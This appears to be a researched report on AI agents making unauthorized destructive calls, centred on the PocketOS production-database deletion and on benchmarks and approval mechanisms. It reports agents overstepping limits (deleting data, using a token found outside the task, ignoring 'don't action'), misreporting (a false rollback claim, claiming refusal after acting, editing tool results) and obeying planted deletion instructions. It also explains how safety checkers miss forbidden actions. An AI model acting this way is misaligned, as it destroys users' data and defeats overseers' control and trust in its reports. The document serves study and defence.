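The proof that keys work assumes that the service stores every key and eventually confirms the result. Real services may do neither, and they don't all accept keys the same way. The header that Jena and colleagues describe was still a draft in October 2026. PayPal uses a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, while Square takes an `idempotency_key` field in the request body. According to the draft, a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless the client knows that server's rules. If an agent guesses the wrong header name, the service may ignore the key without returning an error, leaving the request unprotected against duplication.

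Stripe's *Advanced error handling* shows how complicated recovery can be even with good support for keys. Under the first version of its API, an agent trying to charge for invoice 1042 would have to distinguish these cases:

- If the connection failed, it can repeat the request with the same key and details within 24 hours.
- If it receives a 409 because the first request is still running, it should wait and use the same key. A new key could start a second payment.
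- If it receives a 500, the charge may or may not have gone through. Stripe saves this error, so repeating the request with the same key returns the same 500, even if Stripe later repairs the payment.
- If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, it should stop retrying. Stripe may have deleted the key by then, and a request that reuses it could create a new charge.

In the last two cases, somebody has to find out what happened from other records. Stripe recommends retrieving the payment, inspecting the request in its dashboard and using the notifications it sends about completed operations. It also advises developers to store their own identifier with each payment. If the agent had stored the invoice number with the payment, it could search for that number instead of guessing whether a $49 charge to the same customer was the right one.

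LIMBO and RetryBench don't test expired keys or a saved 500 that never changes, so they can't show whether agents follow these rules. An agent that has learned to repeat a request with the same key until it succeeds could keep receiving the saved error, decide the key is broken and create a new one. The customer might then pay twice. If Stripe's records don't show whether the charge went through, Stripe tells developers to contact its support team before repeating the operation, so the agent should report the charge as unresolved and take no further action on it.

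## Valid calls that nobody authorized

In the timeout tests, the agents were trying to do what the user had asked. But an agent can also send a valid call that works as the agent intended but that nobody wanted.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that those companies depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, then gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

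1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
3. It needed an access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
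4. The token could do much more than manage domains. It had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers, so it also covered production.
5. The agent used `curl` to send Railway's API one request, which contained the operation below.
6. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared from the dashboard too.

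```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Crane said it took nine seconds. The request used GraphQL, so its HTTP method didn't show that it was a deletion. The volume's identifier also didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the rental companies rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

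It did recover the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery. The lasting damage was therefore the outage and the repair work, not the permanent data loss that Crane's first post led readers to expect.

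### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree on the token, the request and the immediate deletion. They disagree on three other points.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, every token has full access | Yes, but the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway stored them in the deleted volume, so they went with it | They looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps off-site copies as well |
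| What did the agent connect to? | The API that Railway encourages agents to use | A legacy endpoint that skipped Railway's newer protections |

Crane was wrong that every token has full access, because Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. But these tokens don't limit which operations the caller can perform there, and Crane wanted one that could only edit domains. A token for the production environment, where a company's public domains usually are, might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway describes finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a customer's behalf.

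The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy of the data survived, although Railway doesn't say which copy it used. Crane still had good reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway had written in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

The agent called the GraphQL API directly instead of going through Railway's MCP server. Abdelwahab recommends that server and argues that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This is too strong, since an agent can use a predefined tool on the wrong target. An agent that has a shell and finds a token on disk can also bypass the server.

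### The missing 48 hours

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to restore the volume. A deletion through the API took effect immediately.

Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a production database by using the same `volumeDelete` operation on the wrong volume (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, quoted the API documentation's warning about this, and said the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer's post doesn't mention an agent, so a person probably made much the same mistake.

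The warning was accurate about the lack of a grace period, but it could only help a caller who read it before making the call. It also fits poorly with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway has always aimed to make every action reversible.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed the API so that deletions wait 48 hours and customers can undo them. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens, so that they can see how much access each token gives. With the new delay, the agent's call would have been reversible, though PocketOS might still have gone offline until somebody noticed and restored the volume.

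### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane and many headline writers called this a written confession.

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model writes an explanation, like any other text, by continuing the conversation, which by then included the deletion and a question from the person the agent had harmed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns rather than insight, and that they can be sycophantic. An apology for guessing and not checking would fit almost any destructive mistake, so the agent could have written it whatever the reason for the call.

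Railway's account confirms the call described in the reply, and Crane reports that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own. But the main rule it quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with `curl`, so the call didn't break the rule as worded, though it clearly went against the rule's purpose.

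A log of what the agent wrote and did before the deletion would be better evidence, if the agent couldn't edit it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a different incident, a 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

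### Replit, an inbox and a television series

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically. It also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans, according to Fortune (2025).

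The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but his post in LatestLY shows that the rollback worked. Some reports called the agent's false statement a lie, though nothing published shows whether the agent had any information about the rollback feature at the time.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tried the agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026, she connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page has more cautious wording, that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. The evidence for the incident is almost entirely Yue's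 own account.

In Crane's account, PocketOS had a general rule against destructive commands, whereas Yue had specifically told her agent to wait, and it acted anyway. She had also tested it first on a small inbox, but its good behaviour there was a poor guide to what it would do on a real one.

The third case probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, citing unnamed sources who said the production company had given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in English the next day in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had already described AI's role as disputed.

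The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, a backup had failed and no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but editing it again pushed the premiere into 2027. TV4's finding is also one party's account, but it is better evidence than the original claim because it comes from a named executive and an investigation rather than anonymous sources.

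### Why incidents give no rate

These cases don't show how often agents overstep, because nobody publishes the total number of times agents acted. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That would be 0.7% of tasks if agents carried out 100,000 in that period, but 0.0007% if they carried out 100 million.

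The number of cases is uncertain too. The public knows about Yue's inbox because she posted about it, but many companies have reasons to keep quiet about a deleted database. A count could also be too high, since one that relied on the first reports of the Swedish deletion would include an agent incident that probably never happened.

Incident records can also be wrong about the outcome. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes "significant data loss" to the deletion, although Railway recovered the data. An increase in reports could mean that agents misbehave more often, that more people use them, or that journalists are more interested in the subject.

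### How often agents overstep in tests

A controlled test avoids these problems because the researchers know how many tasks they ran. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorized. They turned these into 44 tasks, then changed the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to make another 242. The benchmark, AuthorizationBench, covers ten areas, including office work, shopping, healthcare and software development.

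Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and the actions that the instruction doesn't permit. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then told the user the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

In every task, the agent is technically able to overstep but can finish without doing so. Each task also includes something that makes overstepping tempting. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, an old instruction may still seem to apply, or an urgent item may sit next to the ones the user mentioned. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious, such as a document containing instructions from an attacker. The agent can ask a simulated user for permission, but the user says nothing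 unless asked.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three hosts. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's host to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in the same host, both at high effort. A language model judged whether the agent had overstepped, and it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs.

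Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The benchmark doesn't support this, because the researchers built every task around a known failure or a variation on one. Most everyday tasks are probably less likely to lead an agent to overstep. The 19.2% rate could also be too low for the benchmark's own tasks, because the judge counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task.

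The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping causes no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% |
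| Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped. They were slightly less likely to overstep when the action would cause harm, such as losing data or money, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The harm and pressure comparisons each used matched tasks that differed only in the factor being tested. Ordinary pressure led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did, possibly because developers train models specifically to resist attackers, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. PocketOS fits the more common pattern because the agent met an ordinary obstacle rather than an attack.

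Being good at the tasks didn't keep models from overstepping either. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped most often. Of all completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, almost the same as the rate for all runs. A company that checks only whether the work got done would miss these actions.

Some agents overstepped and still didn't finish the task. In one task, the user wanted a quarterly sales or performance target stored somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running programs and settings, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. Like the PocketOS agent when it needed a token, it searched places unrelated to its task.

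Agents overstepped less in runs where they asked the user, and this held for every model, at both effort levels and in every host. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). But the agents chose whether to ask, so asking may not be what reduced overstepping. They may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, and they might have stayed within those limits anyway. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, while a busy person might approve some without reading them.

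The tasks were limited to five minutes and 35 steps. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks before it went wrong, and a five-minute test can't measure how often that happens.

### Whether agents know when to stop

An agent that never acts would never overstep, so a low rate of overstepping doesn't show that an agent is useful. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both overstepping and needless refusal with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other differs in one detail that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. For example, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing. In the second task, the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one, so the agent should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

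The details cover eight problems, including missing information, contradictory instructions, a failed tool and an action with unusually high stakes. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one version and holds back in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The researchers tested 17 models in four hosts. The table shows three of them and the average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
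|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for the best results but made opposite kinds of mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting. If the two abilities were independent, an average agent would pass about 0.806 × 0.591 ≈ 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual 45.7%. An agent's skill at a task therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will recognise when not to do the task.

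The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing data than when it only asked for information. In cases where they should have held back, they did so 58.5% of the time when the task involved changing data and 61.8% of the time when it only asked for information. They often failed despite having the information they needed. When an agent could discover the problem only while working, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already shown it.

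In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't say that anything was wrong, so the user might assume the work was done. In another 2.6% (115 runs), it took the action and then claimed to have refused. In some runs, an agent cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller with no flight. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

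Half of the pairs are only requests for information, so the scores don't measure only dangerous calls. GPT-5.4 judged the agents' answers and was also one of the models tested. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and neither benchmark included Claude Opus 4.6 or the GPT-6 models. Later models may be better at holding back, but getting better at tasks doesn't guarantee this. Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

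### Who is to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of how much responsibility the model bears. Cursor had promised in its documentation that guardrails could stop commands from destroying production environments, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane argued that instructions in a prompt are only advice to a model, so the limits have to be in the API and the token system, where a program enforces them. Chandler quotes a critic who similarly complains that developers add guardrails after the fact, often as "extra instructions pleading with the bot".

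This argument is strong. Yue's instruction was about as clear as possible, and by her account the agent didn't follow it. But PocketOS isn't a clean test of whether an agent would follow a relevant rule, because the rule the agent quoted covered only git commands.

Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab admitted that the API lacked the dashboard's protection and that the token screen led customers towards broad access. He also stressed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Programmers also criticised Railway. The Daily WTF, a website about bad software, expressed alarm that every Railway token seemed to have full privileges. It relied on Crane's claim, which Railway's list of narrower tokens contradicts.

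Many readers blamed PocketOS instead. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would give an agent permission to run `volumeDelete`. PocketOS hadn't done so knowingly, but it had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its most recent backup outside Railway's system was three months old. Another commenter suspected that developers like Crane let their agents run everything automatically. Crane doesn't mention in the post whether Cursor asked anyone before running the command. This matters because PocketOS bears more of the responsibility if a person approved the call without reading it.

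Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented by the time the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware. A reply on Cursor's forum about a different case suggests how responsibility can shift among the user, Cursor and the model. In the thread *CRITICAL*, a user complained that an agent had deleted a file and tried to hide it. The reply said this can happen when the user has turned on automatic running and turned off deletion protection. It attributed the agent's misleading answer to the language model, "not Cursor".

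These explanations can all be true, because each of four companies could have prevented the loss on its own. Anthropic could have trained a model that asks before it deletes anything. Cursor could have held the command until somebody approved it, PocketOS could have kept the token out of the model's reach, and Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to the API. The model did make the choice that led to the loss, and a better token system wouldn't make it acceptable to use a credential created for another purpose. Railway's part is the easiest to establish, because it had the safeguard, knew that the API lacked it, and added it within days of the deletion.

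Blame also affects who pays. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, though he was not obliged to. A customer may also need logs that belong to the company they are making a claim against.

Hua and colleagues propose that vendors make promises a program can check, such as no destructive action without permission, and deposit money to back them. The host records every call, and the customer regularly receives a signed fingerprint of the log, so the vendor can't change the log without detection. If an independent verifier finds a broken promise, the customer receives a fixed payment. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. It missed many of the others because the only record of what the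 user had allowed was ordinary conversation, which the program couldn't interpret. When the host stored permissions as separate, structured records, detection rose to 79.8%. The false alarm rate was about 7% in both versions.

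## Who asks a person before a destructive call runs

An approval step holds a call until a person permits it. For an MCP tool, either the host or the server can provide this step, but developers on each side often leave it to the other.

### Two places to stop a call

Suppose an agent tries to delete a database called `orders`. The host can show the user the call and wait for an answer before sending anything. If it doesn't, the server can still ask, but only through the host, because the server has no window of its own. This is called elicitation. Since the July release of the protocol, the server replies to the call with a question instead of a result, roughly like this:

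```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"confirm_drop": {
   "method": "elicitation/create",
   "params": {
     "mode": "form",
     "message": "Permanently delete database 'orders'?",
     "requestedSchema": {
       "type": "object",
       "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean"}},
       "required": ["confirm"]}}}}}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can ask the user to confirm a destructive call, such as deleting a database, through a feature called elicitation. The host shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the specification lets the server either refuse the call (failing closed) or run it without asking (failing open).

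Some servers instead require a confirmation argument:

```json
{"name": "drop_database",
 "arguments": {"name": "orders", "confirm": true}}
```

The model fills in `confirm` itself, just as it fills in the database's name, so the argument doesn't require a person's approval. At best, it makes the model reconsider. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested a server that deletes notes only when this flag is set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set it on the first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation and without consulting the user.

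Model Context Protocol only recommends that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, so a host with no approval step can still comply.

Labels on tools could help a host decide when to ask a person. The protocol treats a tool without labels as potentially destructive by default. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) described confirmation prompts as the most common use of these labels, but Yao and colleagues found that few hosts use them this way.

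### What servers do by default

Yao and colleagues read the source code of both servers and hosts. They count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The server sample consisted of 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible repositories from the official MCP registry, made up of the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. Two language models from different companies independently classified 366 of the flagged tools, with a third settling disagreements, and the models judged 269 to be destructive. Two people checked 60 of the 366 and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

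The table shows the estimated shares for all destructive tools.

| What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

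An estimated 90% of destructive tools (range 82% to 95%) therefore have no server-side confirmation. This estimate depends heavily on a check of 40 repositories, in which the program had missed 83% of the destructive tools. Among the tools it did flag, only about 70% had no confirmation. Leaving out any one of the 40 repositories barely changes the 90%, but the split between the first two rows is much less certain. The models also classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

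Even servers that ask the user for confirmation can often proceed without it. In the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 proceed anyway and only 38 refuse. Some developers assume the host will ask. One server that controls mapping software skips its own confirmation, according to its instructions, "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

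### What hosts do by default

Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't prompt a person for approval either. They chose 41 popular open-source projects: 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a new installation of each one. A second agent repeated this for 20 of them and reached the same result every time.

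Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default: all 16 toolkits and 16 of the applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n. Seven applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's labels to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code has a model decide. For the other 39 hosts, labelling a tool as destructive did not affect the call.

The total of 32 makes ordinary applications look worse than they are, because a toolkit isn't a finished product. Twelve of the 16 toolkits let developers add an approval step, but developers have to know it is missing.

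Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined a much larger sample, 1,723 open-source applications, and found a blocking approval step in 37.2%. They looked for such a step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether it runs by default. Twenty percent of the applications had neither an approval step nor a list restricting which tools the model could use.

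### Combining the two sides

A person needs to be asked only once, so a host that prompts for approval can make up for a server that doesn't. Yao and colleagues measured the combined effect by pairing each of the 269 destructive tools with each host, weighting each tool by the share of the registry it represented.

In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, the call would run without an approval step. The host prompts for approval in 31.9% of pairs and the server in only 2.9%, so the result depends mainly on which hosts are in the sample. Including the toolkits raises the share of calls that would run without approval to 74.9%.

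Adding seven closed-source applications, among them Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the average from 60.7% to 47.5%. That is almost exactly the figure expected if none of the seven let any call through unapproved ($60.7\% \times 25/32 \approx 47.4\%$). The researchers classified these seven from their documentation, not their code. These percentages weight every application equally, so they don't show what share of real destructive calls run without approval.

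Yao and colleagues also ran agents built with four toolkits against a test server. When the data contained a planted instruction to delete something else, four of five low-cost models carried it out in 479 of 960 runs.

### What better defaults would cost

The researchers then calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives the results for the 25 open-source applications. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

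| Default | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls the server refuses | Harmless flagged tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

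Having hosts relay approval requests to the user helps little because most destructive tools never send any. The strictest server rule stops every unapproved call, but it makes most destructive tools unusable because most hosts can't relay the request. It would also block some calls the user had already approved in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts notify servers when they obtain approval, so that a server has to refuse a call only if the user hasn't been asked about it.

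Asking a person before running any tool not marked as safe has the largest practical benefit. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools mislabeled as read-only or non-destructive. Across all 41 hosts, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when the researchers include destructive tools that their program missed.

This rule would probably trigger more unnecessary prompts than the last column shows. The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% covers only harmless tools that the program flagged as suspicious. It leaves out more than 14,000 unflagged tools, most of which are probably harmless. Many of these would also trigger a prompt unless their developers had labelled them as safe. The rule's benefit therefore depends on whether people still read the prompts when there are many more of them.

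### Whether people read the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these calls are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading.

In a more direct test, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

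The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real data to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though the setting was very different. In that study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third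 group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for prompts about actions beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

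Participants who saw every action approved deleting the timesheet in 12 of 34 cases. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the sessions were short and the prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome $12 insurance they hadn't requested.

The rules provided the weakest protection because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts didn't make people more selective. The model-screened group saw the same seven unrequested actions as the first group, among fewer routine prompts, but approved slightly more of the seven. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause the fatigue that screening is supposed to prevent.

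An approval prompt can also show too little for even a careful user to judge the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show only a command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything in the script. A prompt showing the PocketOS agent's command would have been just as hard to judge.

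Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that hosts not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired of answering.

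### Letting a model screen the calls

Several coding agents now have a model make most of these decisions. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Calls that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check.
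2. A separate model reviews most other calls, including shell commands and outside tools. It sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.
3. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement. If that judgement is to block the call, it reconsiders with more reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.
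5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user.

The reviewing model's input excludes the agent's explanations because they might persuade it to allow a bad call, and tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

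Codex offers a similar feature. Its agent works in a sandbox that restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a second agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that with this feature, Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often, and the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

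An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The requests deliberately left out some of the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the checker let the agent delete another person's. The researchers later added the missing limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

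| Product (checking model) | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 5) | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Qwen 3.7 Max) | 80% | 31% | 20% |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent attempted only 24 forbidden ones, so the rows can't be used to rank the products. The results also don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, which came from a test of obviously dangerous commands. Here, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no checker could have known about it. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action.

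Some mistakes remained because of how the checkers work. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. When the researchers used a common checking procedure that hid these results, the models approved 60% of forbidden cancellations even with the limits stated. Showing the results reduced this to 4%. Hiding tool results is meant to protect the checker from attackers, but it can also hide who owns the job. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

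### The case for and against asking each time

The best reason to ask a person is that they may know something nobody wrote down. Someone who asks an agent to clean up old files usually knows which colleagues' files it must leave alone. A stronger checking model can't reliably supply that information. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger checkers, these missed at least as many forbidden actions as the weaker ones. Asking takes a few seconds of the user's time, which is worth it before a call that would permanently delete a company's data.

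One argument against asking a person to approve every call is that people's attention is limited. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are dangerous. A screening model with the error rates from Anthropic's earlier test would stop about 8 of the 10, along with about 40 harmless calls. If a person reviewed only those 48, one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. The other two dangerous calls would run without review. A person who read all 10,000 prompts carefully might catch all 10 dangerous calls, but one who refused only 13.6% of dangerous calls, as Anthropic's testers did, would catch one or two.

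This comparison favours screening for routine work, but not when one of the two missed calls could delete a production database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests a compromise in which low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones require approval and some are never allowed.

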